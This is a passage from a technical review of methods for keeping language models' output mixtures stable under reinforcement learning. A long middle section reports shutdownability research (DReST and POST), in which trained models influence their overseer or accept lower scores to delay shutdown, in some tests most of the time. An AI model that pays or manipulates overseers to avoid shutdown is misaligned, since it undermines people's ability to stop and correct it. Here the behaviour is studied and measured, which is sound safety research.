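*The Choice of Divergence* applies mass-covering divergences to only some prompts. Its method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers to each training prompt from the starting model. Prompts that the model usually gets right go into a rehearsal set, and the others go into an exploration set. Training then uses only the reward on exploration prompts and only a divergence from the starting model on rehearsal prompts. The divergence is either the forward KL or the more symmetric Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence.

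GX-Chen and colleagues' objection to forward KL penalties therefore doesn't apply directly. They analyzed a penalty traded off against a reward on the same prompt, but the rehearsal prompts have no reward, so the optimum there is the starting model's distribution. A reverse KL divergence on the rehearsal prompts would have the same optimum, so some of the benefit may come from keeping those prompts separate from the rewarded ones.

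The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries for the BIRD benchmark, then tested it on BIRD and on a different benchmark, Spider. Single-try scores use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

| Method | BIRD, one try | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one try | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
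| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| DPH-RL, JS, every prompt in both sets | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

On BIRD, forward and reverse KL were almost equal at pass@16, but on Spider the forward version was five points better. Rehearsing every prompt preserved the most coverage but lowered accuracy on a single try. In mathematics, the JS version raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@k from 65.4% before training to 70.7%, compared with 67.7% for GRPO. For Llama, the JS version reduced the loss of coverage but didn't eliminate it.

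If the clinic's starting model already splits its offers evenly and rarely offers a closed day, the clinic's prompts would go into the rehearsal set, where no reward could favor Tuesday. But the main DPH-RL experiments store only one answer per prompt, and a model that memorized those answers would always offer the same day in reply to a given request. Storing many answers to each request would preserve the split better.

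### Scoring a set of answers

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) scores several attempts together. A set's score is its average reward multiplied by the share of its attempts that are distinct, or zero if all are the same. Every attempt in the set gets the same advantage, so training can reinforce an unsuccessful attempt that made the set more varied.

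When each set has four samples and two days each earn 1, any set containing both days scores 0.5. The expected score is 0.44 at an even split, 0.17 at 90/10 and 0.02 at 99/1, so the objective strongly favors the even split. If Thursday earns only 0.9, the best split is about 51/49. Hamid and colleagues prove more generally that once a successful action becomes common enough, the objective stops pushing the policy toward sets that contain only that action.

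But failures also count as distinct. Two Tuesdays and two Thursdays score 0.5. If a closed day replaces one Tuesday, the average reward falls to 0.75, but three of the four offers are now distinct, so the score rises to 0.56. The best policy for this objective would offer a closed day about 10% of the time. Counting only distinct successful outcomes would remove the incentive to offer closed days.

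In BabyAI, a set of grid worlds where an agent follows written instructions, the method reached 80.2% success on the "Goto" tasks, compared with 73.0% for REINFORCE and 46.2% for PPO. On the hardest tasks, its pass rate over many attempts was around 15% higher than those of the alternatives. On a task of finding triangles in a graph, it found more distinct triangles than PPO but made slightly more errors, as we would expect from the scoring rule.

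*SetPO* (2026) gives each answer a separate bonus for how much it contributes to the group's diversity. It adds this bonus to the answer's GRPO advantage after normalization, so the bonus can still correct an imbalance when every answer is right.

### Who decides which answers are different?

Counting outcomes requires someone to define them. This is easy for the clinic, and HypoSpace does it with exact checks. Hamid and colleagues count two BabyAI attempts as different if the agent visits different sets of rooms. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) has users specify the features that distinguish one attempt from another. For open-ended text, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards differences in genre, style and tone, though a model could do well on all three and still reuse one plot.

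A continuous measure of distance avoids fixed categories but still favors some kinds of variety over others. Wang, Liu and Pan (2025), in *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization*, show that the average distance between samples can be high even when the samples form just two tight clusters. They average the logarithm of the distance instead, which heavily penalizes near-duplicates. This suits an agent that needs many alternatives, but the clinic wants two tight clusters.

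### How much probability should worse outcomes get?

Sampling in proportion to reward also gives probability to mediocre outcomes, which can collectively receive most of it. Suppose two outcomes earn 1 and a hundred others earn 0.1. The two best outcomes together get only 2/12, or 17%, of the probability. This problem doesn't arise in HypoSpace, where invalid answers earn nothing, but it could be serious with a learned reward model that gives partial credit to almost everything.

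Bengio and colleagues note that raising the reward to a power makes the sampler more selective. This suppresses bad outcomes, but it also amplifies small differences between good ones. Cubing the rewards in this example would give the two best outcomes 95% of the probability. If Thursday earned 0.9, cubing would also move the clinic's split from 53/47 to 58/42, and a tenth power would move it to 74/26.

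The zero point of the reward also matters. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which policy maximizes expected reward, but it would reduce the two best outcomes' share in the example from 17% to about 3.5%. Reward models trained on comparisons between answers have no natural zero, and their scores can be negative, so developers would have to choose a scale before "proportional to reward" had a definite meaning.

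## Can an agent be trained to a mixture chosen in advance?

The most thorough attempt to train a chosen mixture comes from research on shutting AI agents down. An agent can't pursue most goals after shutdown, so an agent with the wrong goals may try to prevent it. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about when shutdown happens. An agent's trajectory is everything it does before shutdown, so a later shutdown means a longer trajectory. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), agents often resist shutdown to gain something later, and an agent that doesn't favor longer trajectories lacks that motive.

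Training the agent to prefer early shutdown would cause a different problem, because the agent might misbehave on purpose to get shut down. The researchers therefore train it to choose at random between the available trajectory lengths, using DReST, a reward that shrinks when the agent repeats a length.

### What it means to lack a preference

Under Thornley and colleagues' behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. A 60/40 split therefore counts as a lack of preference, as an even split does. Taken literally, the definition implies that no softmax policy has preferences, because a softmax policy gives every option a nonzero probability. In their experiments, they avoid this problem by measuring how random the agent's choices are.

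The target behaviour is to pick a length at random and then always take the best trajectory of that length. This is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

A small improvement to one of two tied options makes it the better choice, but a POST agent can keep choosing at random after such an improvement. It always chooses a long trajectory with two coins over a long one with one coin, but it chooses at random between either of these and a short trajectory with one coin. No scoring of the three trajectories could produce this pattern, because the short one would have to tie with both long ones, which have different scores. A fixed reward on trajectories therefore can't make POST optimal.

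### From random choice to allowing shutdown

Thornley and colleagues argue that such an agent wouldn't also have to choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a deployed agent is never certain when shutdown will happen. Resisting might cut the probability of early shutdown from 99% to 1%, but early and late shutdown both remain possible whether or not it resists. The agent is then choosing between two gambles over the same trajectory lengths, and POST doesn't require it to randomize between those.

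They give the example of an ice cream shop that picks your free flavor by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference among the flavors, you won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent with no preference among lengths shouldn't use resources to make one of them more likely. Resisting shutdown does make some lengths more likely, and it almost always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. The researchers prove that POST, together with several further conditions, rules out resistance whenever it takes resources away from those goals.

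The most important condition is that the agent won't make sacrifices to shift probabilities. Thornley and colleagues mainly argue that such sacrifices would be wasteful, since the agent could get the same shift without them by changing its random choices elsewhere. This is a reason to expect training to remove the behaviour, but not a guarantee that it will. They call the argument "somewhat speculative" themselves, and later experiments tested it directly.

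### NEUTRALITY and USEFULNESS

The researchers measure the two parts of POST separately and write their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words. NEUTRALITY is outcome entropy where the outcome is the length, so it ranges from 0 to 1 bit when there are two lengths.

USEFULNESS is the expected share of the available score that the agent achieves, given the length it has chosen:

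USEFULNESS = Σ P(l) × (average score at length l) / (best possible average score at length l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l.

In the main test environment, the best coin within reach is worth 2 on the shorter trajectory and 3 on the longer one. An agent that chooses each length half the time and always takes the best coin for that length scores 1 on both USEFULNESS and NEUTRALITY. An agent that always chooses the longer trajectory and takes its best coin also scores 1 on USEFULNESS, but 0 on NEUTRALITY.

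USEFULNESS does not count all the coins an agent loses by randomizing. The first agent collects 2.5 coins on average and the second collects 3, but both have the same USEFULNESS. The measure has to work this way, because a measure based on total coins would penalize the mixture.

### How DReST rewards variety

Training groups a series of attempts at the same task, called mini-episodes, into a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, the reward is

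λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

- c is the score the agent achieved.
- m is the highest score possible at the length it chose.
- a is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which it chose that length.
- k is the number of lengths available.
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m gives the best trajectory of each length the same value, and the power of λ then reduces the reward for a length each time the agent repeats it. The term (i−1)/k is the same for every length in a given mini-episode, so it favors none of them. It keeps the power of λ close to 1 when the agent has used the lengths equally often.

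Suppose there are two lengths and two mini-episodes, λ is 0.9, and the agent always achieves the best score for its chosen length. The first mini-episode earns 1. The second earns 0.9^0.5 = 0.949 if the agent repeats its choice, or 0.9^(−0.5) = 1.054 if it switches. An agent that picks each length half the time repeats its choice half the time, so its expected total is 1 + (0.949 + 1.054)/2 = 2.001. The second column of totals shows the same calculation for 32 mini-episodes.

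| Policy | Expected total, 2 mini-episodes | Expected total, 32 mini-episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 2.001 | 32.7 |
| 90/10 | 1.968 | 22.9 |
| Always the same length | 1.949 | 15.9 |
| Alternating, which requires memory | 2.054 | 32.9 |

With only two mini-episodes, the even split is less than 3% better than always choosing the same length. With 32, it earns about twice as much.

The last row shows why the researchers withhold memory. The agent observes the same thing at the start of every mini-episode, so it can't tell what it chose before and has to use the same probabilities each time. An agent that could count its choices could do even better than by alternating. It would earn about 39 by choosing one length 21 times and then the other 11 times, because the second length would have a large multiplier by then.

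For the clinic, the day would replace the length. If a group of 32 replies already contained 20 Tuesdays and 11 Thursdays, the last reply would earn about 2.6 times as much reward for Thursday as for Tuesday. If Thursday's basic reward were 10% lower and the developers didn't correct for this, the split would settle at about 53% Tuesday and 47% Thursday, provided training credited each reply only with its own reward.

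### Is an even split always optimal?

Thornley and colleagues present a theorem that any policy with the highest expected total over a meta-episode of at least two mini-episodes is maximally USEFUL and maximally NEUTRAL. The USEFULNESS part holds because the multiplier is always positive, so a better trajectory of the same length always earns more. The NEUTRALITY part holds in both examples in the table but fails for longer meta-episodes.

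With λ = 0.9 and 64 mini-episodes, as in the main experiment, the expected total is about 66.9 for an even split and 67.6 for a 70/30 split. By the last mini-episode, the 70/30 agent has typically chosen one length 44 times and the other 19 times. The multipliers are then about 0.27 for the more frequent length and 3.7 for the other, so the agent's next choice earns about 1.3 on average, compared with about 1 if it had used both lengths about equally often. A long imbalance can therefore raise later rewards on average, and the proof fails because it relies on the false assumption that evening out an earlier choice never lowers later rewards.

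This error probably has little effect on training. If an update credits each choice only with the reward from its own mini-episode, the less common length always earns more, so the policy moves back toward an even split. The 70/30 policy comes out ahead only when earlier choices also get credit for raising later multipliers, and even then by about 1%.

Like IPS-GRPO, DReST can correct an imbalance only when a group contains both outcomes. If the agent chose one length 99% of the time, about 72% of groups of 32 would contain only that length.

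### The first gridworld agents

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on agents that move around a small grid collecting coins. Entering one cell presses a button that delays shutdown. The agents stored a separate set of probabilities for each situation instead of a neural network, and learned through REINFORCE. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins they collected.

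The DReST agents reached an average NEUTRALITY of 0.9945, or a split of about 54/46. The ordinary agents averaged 0.199, or about 97/3 in favor of the longer trajectory. USEFULNESS was 0.900 with DReST and 0.936 without it. DReST agents also came close to an even split in eight other grids, including one where the shorter trajectory offered the better coin.

The agents started by moving in every direction with equal probability, and the researchers forced some moves to be random to avoid entropy collapse. The forced moves made up half of all moves at first and fell to 0.1% by halfway through training. The experiment therefore did not test whether DReST can restore randomness to a policy that has already collapsed.

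In a separate test, the researchers stopped dividing by m and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. NEUTRALITY remained above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. An entropy of 0.5 bits allows a split as uneven as 89/11, but an ordinary reward would eliminate the mixture at a much smaller difference in value.

The results also depended on λ and the length of the meta-episode. When λ was close to 1 or meta-episodes were short, agents had little incentive to vary their choices. When λ was low and meta-episodes were long, some multipliers became so large that training was unstable and USEFULNESS was lower.

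### Neural networks in unfamiliar grids

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved to neural networks. They used PPO and A2C, a related policy-gradient method, to train agents on 976 grids, then tested them on others. The results below are averages over five runs of 100 million steps.

| Training | NEUTRALITY, training grids | NEUTRALITY, test grids | USEFULNESS, training grids | USEFULNESS, test grids |
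|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.947 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.886 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.911 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.839 | 0.769 | 0.921 | 0.742 |

The A2C agents trained with DReST kept most of the possible randomness without an entropy bonus, while the PPO agents trained with an ordinary reward came to choose the same length essentially every time despite having one. This is good evidence that DReST itself maintained the mixture.

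If every grid had the same NEUTRALITY, a score of 0.75 would correspond to a split of about 79/21. But the score is an average, so agents could split their choices almost evenly in most grids and be nearly deterministic in the rest.

The DReST agents were also more USEFUL in new grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomness prevented overfitting, which is plausible because the gap between training and test scores was smaller with DReST.

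The mixture transferred better when the training grids were more varied. After 20 million steps, PPO agents trained on only 34 grids had a NEUTRALITY of 0.846 in training but 0.524 in testing. Adding reflected, rotated and shifted versions of those grids raised the test figure to 0.805. An agent can therefore learn to randomize in familiar situations without learning to do so more generally.

### Language models

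In the April 2026 version of the paper, Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on written descriptions of similar choices, without a KL penalty. On 1,000 test prompts with larger coin values than in training, average NEUTRALITY was 0.966 and USEFULNESS was 1. In one set of answers, the model chose the longer trajectory 436 times and the shorter one 564 times. A model trained with an ordinary reward chose the longer one every time.

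The DReST model answered randomly, but it tended to justify whichever option it had picked as if it firmly preferred that option. In one sample it wrote that pressing the button was optimal because this gave access to the more valuable coin, and in another it wrote that not pressing it was optimal.

A July revision used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and reported that both stayed neutral and useful in unfamiliar contexts. The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their earlier language-model results. Varying the order can make a model look more random than it is, because a model that always picks the first option will choose each length half the time, even though its answer to any particular prompt is certain.

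A follow-up in October repeated the experiments on four larger models, which reasoned briefly before answering. The prompts described tasks such as analyzing a dataset, and most offered a better and a worse result at each of two shutdown times. Each model made one pass through 2,048 prompts, giving 32 answers to each. The tests used kinds of tasks that did not appear in training.

| Model | NEUTRALITY before training | After training with an ordinary reward | After training with DReST |
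|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.231 | 0.031 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.759 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.118 | 0.058 | 0.648 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.880 |

USEFULNESS was at least 0.99 in every case. The NEUTRALITY scores come from only eight answers per prompt, so even a perfectly even policy would average about 0.90 because of chance imbalances. gpt-oss-20b scored close to that. Estimates from answers with the options in the same order differed by at most 0.06 from estimates from answers split between two orders, so option order explains little of the randomness in this version.

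These models were nearly deterministic before training. Gemma's initial score of 0.027 would mean a split of about 99.7/0.3 between the options if the score were the same for every prompt. DReST therefore created most of the randomness it later maintained. A model that rarely samples one option on most prompts may still sample it on a few, and what it learns from those prompts can carry over to the others.

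### Do these models stop paying to avoid shutdown?

The random choices matter for safety only if they make agents less willing to resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues first tested this in April with 100 prompts in which the model could influence the person overseeing it. In their example, leaving the overseer alone gives a 90% chance of early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10% chance of late shutdown with 46, an average of 23.5 coins. Influencing the overseer raises the chance of late shutdown to 75% but reduces the coins to 8 for early shutdown and 30 for late, an average of 24.5. An agent that maximizes expected coins would therefore influence the overseer, while an agent that won't give up coins to change its shutdown time would not.

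The model trained with an ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the DReST model. But a model that answered every question by flipping a coin would influence the overseer 50% of the time, so the DReST model's result could reflect general randomness.

The October tests addressed this more carefully. The main test had 500 prompts in which the model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at both possible times. Doing so always raised the expected score. In a second test with 300 prompts, it raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. The table shows how often models made this trade.

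| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, ordinary reward | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

In every case, DReST reduced how often models paid to change their trajectory length, even though its training prompts involved no uncertainty about shutdown. This supports the prediction that choosing randomly between lengths makes a model less willing to pay for such a change. But the theory predicts that models will never pay, and on the main test all four still paid about two thirds of the time or more.

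General randomness can't explain all of the drop. It would pull each rate toward 50%, but Qwen's rate on the small-gain test fell from 62.1% before training to 44.6% after. Granite's 48.3% is weaker evidence because its results varied by about seven points between runs. Raising the untrained Qwen model's temperature to 1.6 changed its rates by at most about two points, though no temperature made it as random as DReST did.

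The control tests also suggest that the change was fairly specific. When influencing shutdown improved the score at one or both lengths without lowering it at either, DReST models influenced it at least 94.6% of the time. When doing so lowered both the scores and the expected score, they did so no more than 8% of the time. They almost never gave up score for an earlier shutdown. The models had therefore not simply become unable to compare options or reluctant to act on anything connected with shutdown.

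All of these tests put the shutdown times, scores and probabilities in the prompt. An agent doing real work would have to estimate them, and might not notice that an action affects its shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan tests with more complex agents. They acknowledge that training agents to satisfy POST robustly could be as hard as training them to have the right goals, in which case POST would be a poor backup. They hope training for POST is easier, because a trajectory's length is simple to observe and reward.

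### Teaching the distribution from examples

DReST aims for an even split, but developers may want another mixture, such as 70% Tuesday and 30% Thursday. If they know the mixture in advance, they can teach it through supervised fine-tuning, using many example replies to the same request in those proportions. The usual training loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

where p is the model's probability of offering Tuesday. The loss is lowest at p = 0.7. For a softmax policy, Tuesday's logit moves at 0.7 − p and Thursday's moves at the same rate in the opposite direction. The log-odds in favor of Tuesday therefore fall at a rate of 0.4 when the split is 90/10 and 0.58 when it is 99/1.

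Supervised training corrects the policy more strongly as it nears collapse because the developers supply the examples. Those examples still include Thursday even if the model has almost stopped offering it, whereas DReST can reward Thursday only when the model samples it. But supervised training requires a list of acceptable answers and their proportions, while DReST requires only a score and a way to recognize which outcome occurred.

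*Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024), an early example of the supervised approach, fine-tuned models to spread their probability over all valid answers. The behaviour generalized to other tasks and distributions.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) used a broader range of targets, with more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Some tasks involved numerical distributions, and others involved people's differing preferences. On datasets held out from training, the tuned models often covered more of the valid answers and matched the target distribution better than the pretrained models or their instruction-tuned versions. A model can therefore learn to follow the distribution a task calls for, as well as memorize one split.

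## Would the trained mixture survive later training?

Suppose the clinic's developers have trained their model to offer Tuesday and Thursday equally often, and then train it again, perhaps to make it more accurate or to teach it a new task. The new objective mainly determines what happens to the split, though the starting point still matters when that objective favors neither day or when training stops early.

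The table gives a prediction for five kinds of later training. A derived prediction comes from a calculation on a simple softmax policy.

| Later training | Predicted fate of a 50/50 split | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture-rewarding objective continues | Stays close to 50/50 | Derived, and measured only within single DReST runs |
| Both outcomes earn the same | Drifts, faster if failures are common | Derived, with indirect measurements |
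| One outcome earns 0.1 more | Heads toward 100/0 | Derived, and measured on a similar mixture |
| One outcome earns 0.1 more, with a KL penalty of strength 0.05 toward the mixed policy | Settles at about 88/12 (0.53 bits) | Derived |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | Shifts in an unknown direction, probably further if the training changes the model more | Extrapolated from measurements of forgetting |

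Cullen and colleagues don't report training any of their DReST models further under a different objective, either in the main text of the April paper or in the October update. The evidence for language models therefore comes from experiments on other kinds of variety.

### If the mixture's own reward continues

DReST gives less reward for a repeated trajectory length, so it should keep the policy near an even split between lengths for as long as it applies. But later training often adds other terms to the reward. For example, developers might add a bonus for completing extra work, which longer trajectories would earn more often.

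The earlier example, with two mini-episodes and λ at 0.9, shows how large a bonus the mixture can withstand. The second mini-episode pays 0.949 for repeating a length and 1.054 for switching. Let p be the probability of the longer trajectory and δ the bonus it earns in each mini-episode. The expected total is

1 + 0.949 × (p² + (1 − p)²) + 1.054 × 2p(1 − p) + 2δp.

Raising p brings in more of the bonus, at a rate of 2δ. Above one half it also causes more repetition, which costs 0.211 × (2p − 1). These rates are equal at

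p = 0.5 + 4.74δ.

Mixing ends when this reaches 1, which happens when δ is about 0.105. A bonus worth about a tenth of the ordinary reward would eliminate the shorter trajectory even with DReST still running. If training credits each choice only with the reward from its own mini-episode, the pull toward an even split is half as strong, and mixing ends when δ is about 0.053.

Longer meta-episodes are much more robust. The table compares the best splits for two mini-episodes and for 32, the number Cullen and colleagues used.

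| Bonus δ | 2 mini-episodes | 32 mini-episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 59/41 | 51/49 |
| 0.05 | 74/26 | 52/48 |
| 0.10 | 97/3 | 53/47 |
| 0.20 | 100/0 | 56/44 |

A reward for variety also protects only the kind of variety it measures. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with several methods designed to preserve diversity. Over three training seeds, the range of mathematical approaches overlapped with that of plain GRPO, and in 200-step runs it kept declining. The paper attributes this to the methods optimizing surface-level diversity. If the clinic's developers kept rewarding varied wording, the wording should stay varied, but the split between days could still drift.

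### If both outcomes earn the same

An exactly even split stays even under the exact gradient. Real training adds sampling noise, and failures widen any imbalance the noise creates. The split should therefore drift, at a speed that depends on the failure rate and the training settings.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, are more optimistic. They prove that, under certain conditions and with rewards of 0 or 1, policy gradient converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. If a model starts at 50% Tuesday, 30% Thursday and 20% closed days, that policy is 62.5% Tuesday and 37.5% Thursday, which keeps the original ratio between the open days.

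This conflicts with the earlier calculation for the same starting point, in which the split passes 75/25 and keeps widening. The difference seems to come from what counts as a step. The theorem's argument alternates between two complete operations, discarding the wrong answers and then fitting the policy to what remains. A complete fit reproduces the 62.5/37.5 split immediately. Ordinary gradient training moves only part of the way each time, and on a softmax policy these partial steps favor the more common outcome. The theorem therefore describes natural gradient well but overstates how well the methods developers mostly use preserve the split. The drift from the predicted split can still be slow when failures are rare.

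Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) ran the closest experiment to this case in *EliteReplay*. Their model answered questions by writing database queries, and several differently structured queries could be correct for the same question. They used a base model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, to search for varied correct solutions, fine-tuned it on an archive of those solutions, and then trained it further with GRPO, which rewarded only correctness. They counted strategies by comparing the structure of the queries.

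| Training | Accuracy on one try | Solved within 128 tries | Distinct correct strategies in 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the archive, then GRPO | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO with continued replay of the archive | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |
| GRPO with continued replay of ordinary samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |

Plain GRPO, without the varied examples first, also ended with 3.0 strategies. So the examples made no visible difference to this count after training with a reward that did not depend on variety. Coverage also fell, from the 74.6% of questions that the fine-tuned model had solved within 128 tries before GRPO.

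This result is discouraging for trained mixtures, but the clinic's case is easier in one respect. The fine-tuned model got at most 37% of its single tries right, and frequent failures make the probabilities of equally rewarded outcomes diverge. A clinic model that almost never fails by offering a closed day should drift more slowly. Moussa and colleagues also taught a broad set of strategies rather than a chosen split, so we can't estimate a rate of drift from their numbers. They noticed that training sometimes settled on a strategy the base model had rarely used, which could be due to chance or to a difference in how reliably the model carries out each strategy.

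*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tracked diversity among correct answers over eight passes through the training data. On a task called PantryPlan, diversity approached zero in runs without replay with the smaller models, while runs with replay kept several kinds of solution. Replay didn't help on a harder mathematical task, where answers remained concentrated under all four methods.

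### Self-distillation can favor the majority

A later training method can also favor one outcome even when the checker doesn't. In self-distillation, for example, a student copy of the model imitates a teacher copy that is given a correct answer. If Tuesday is already more common, that answer will usually be Tuesday, which makes the teacher even more likely to choose Tuesday.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive the policy this leads to. If a fixed teacher sees demonstrations y′, the best student policy is

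π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp( average of log[ π₀(y | y′) / π₀(y) ] / (1 + β) ),

where π₀ is the starting policy and β is the strength of a KL penalty toward it. The average is over demonstrations. An answer gains probability if seeing the demonstrations makes it more likely, even though every correct answer is equally good.

Suppose that seeing a day in a demonstration multiplies the odds of that day by four. If the demonstrations show Tuesday 60% of the time, the best policy without a KL penalty is a 66/34 split. If the student then becomes the teacher and the process repeats, the next two splits are 76/24 and 86/14. An even split is an unstable equilibrium in this example.

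In a small simulation with two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation collapsed to one region at every strength of KL penalty, while GRPO kept both with any nonzero penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find paths through graphs, using several increasingly varied sets of outside demonstrations. The resulting models used few kinds of path, however varied the demonstrations were. A developer could therefore include many Thursday examples in the clinic model's demonstrations and still get a model that mostly chooses Tuesday.

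### If one outcome earns more

Here the objective removes the mixture, and only the speed is uncertain. If the two-outcome softmax policy again starts from an even split with a learning rate of 0.1, 1,000 steps on the exact gradient move it to about 94/6 when the reward gap is 0.1, but only to about 72/28 when the gap is 0.02. With the smaller gap, someone who looked after a short run might think the mixture had partly survived.

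GRPO would be much faster because its normalization turns a tiny gap into a large advantage. With groups of eight, it would reach 99/1 in roughly 220 steps, no matter how small the gap was.

Barzdukas and colleagues' two-character experiment is the best measured example. They had deliberately trained the mixture into the model, and reinforcement learning on 480 prompts removed it. However, the reward gap on those prompts was large, so we can't infer from the experiment how long a mixture would last if the gap were small.

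Cullen and colleagues' comparison models provide weaker evidence. Their ordinary reward is a tenth of the task score. In one example prompt, the best early result scores 5 and the best late result scores 9, so the rewards differ by 0.4. Training with this reward removed most of Qwen3-14B's randomness, but that model had little randomness to begin with. A mixture trained with DReST might take longer to disappear, if only because it starts closer to even.

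### Pulling the policy back toward the mixture

A KL penalty can limit the damage if its reference is the mixed policy. At the predicted 88/12 split, Thursday still gets about one offer in eight.

Developers could easily choose the wrong reference model. Gemma 4 12B, for example, was almost deterministic before DReST training. If the developers of such a model kept that original version as the reference in a later run, the penalty would pull the model away from the mixture they had just trained.

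The 88/12 figure also assumes that rewards keep their original scale. Standard GRPO normalizes the advantage but not the KL penalty, so a reward gap of 0.1 acts like a gap of about 2 or more. A penalty coefficient of 0.05 is then far too weak, and the balance point is indistinguishable from 100/0. I suspect people often miss this because the coefficient looks the same in both set-ups.

Moussa and colleagues use replay, which adds a supervised loss on the archived solutions, with a weight of 0.05 against 0.95 for GRPO. Suppose the clinic's archive holds equal numbers of Tuesday and Thursday answers, each one token long. The replay loss then moves Tuesday's logit at a rate of 0.05 × (0.5 − p), where p is Tuesday's probability. This pull is strongest as the policy approaches 100% Tuesday, whereas the pull of a KL penalty fades.

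With a reward gap of 0.1 on its original scale, this replay term would hold the split at about 80/20. Under GRPO with groups of eight, the split would be about 99/1. Little of the mixture would remain, but Thursday would still be sampled often enough that a later change of reward could bring it back. In the database experiments there was no reward gap between correct answers, so replay only had to correct drift. Accuracy on a single try was 4.4 points lower with replay than with fine-tuning followed by GRPO alone.

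### If the later training is about something else

Fine-tuning on data unrelated to the choice of day can still change how often the model offers each day, because the same weights produce every answer. Most research on this problem measures forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning to GRPO with no KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, GRPO had preserved much more of the model's earlier performance on those benchmarks. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the benchmarks.

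They traced the difference to how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, measured by KL divergence from the starting model. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network trained on images and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight change was a much poorer predictor.

The image experiment contains ties. The network had to name any even digit when shown an even digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so many distributions over labels were equally correct. Supervised training on an arbitrary choice of correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. But when the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs and trained on those, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the training targets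 are from what the model already does, and reinforcement learning stays close because the model generates its own samples.

For the clinic, this suggests that later reinforcement learning on an unrelated task is safer than fine-tuning on someone else's examples. I would not rely on this heavily, because the benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, which can miss changes that matter to a mixture. If unrelated training shifted the gap between two logits by 1, a model that gave the right answer 99% of the time would still give it 97% of the time, and few benchmarks would detect the change. The same shift would turn a 50/50 split into 73/27. A softmax policy's probabilities are most sensitive to its logits at an even split, so later training can erode a mixture while the model's ordinary skills appear intact.

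Other results show that a loss of variety can spread from some prompts to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers even on questions the model hadn't solved, where it had received no reward for any answer. The paper's explanation is that the narrowing of answers on solved questions carries over to unsolved ones. Moussa and colleagues' models also lost variety on a separate benchmark of ambiguous database questions, each with two valid readings. The base model covered both readings within 128 tries on 37.0% of questions, compared with 4.2% after GRPO and 27.0% with continued replay. The benchmark had the same format as the training data, so it tests whether the loss spreads to related data more than to unrelated data.

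The same team tested its database-trained models on mathematics, which is a bigger jump. Three of the four comparison methods, all based on reinforcement learning, left the model below its starting accuracy of 28.3%, while the version with replay reached 35.5%. Petrenko and colleagues' models, which moved between mathematics and everyday app tasks, also learned the second task poorly if training on the first had narrowed them. Reinforcement learning may therefore still cause some forgetting, even if it causes less than supervised training does.

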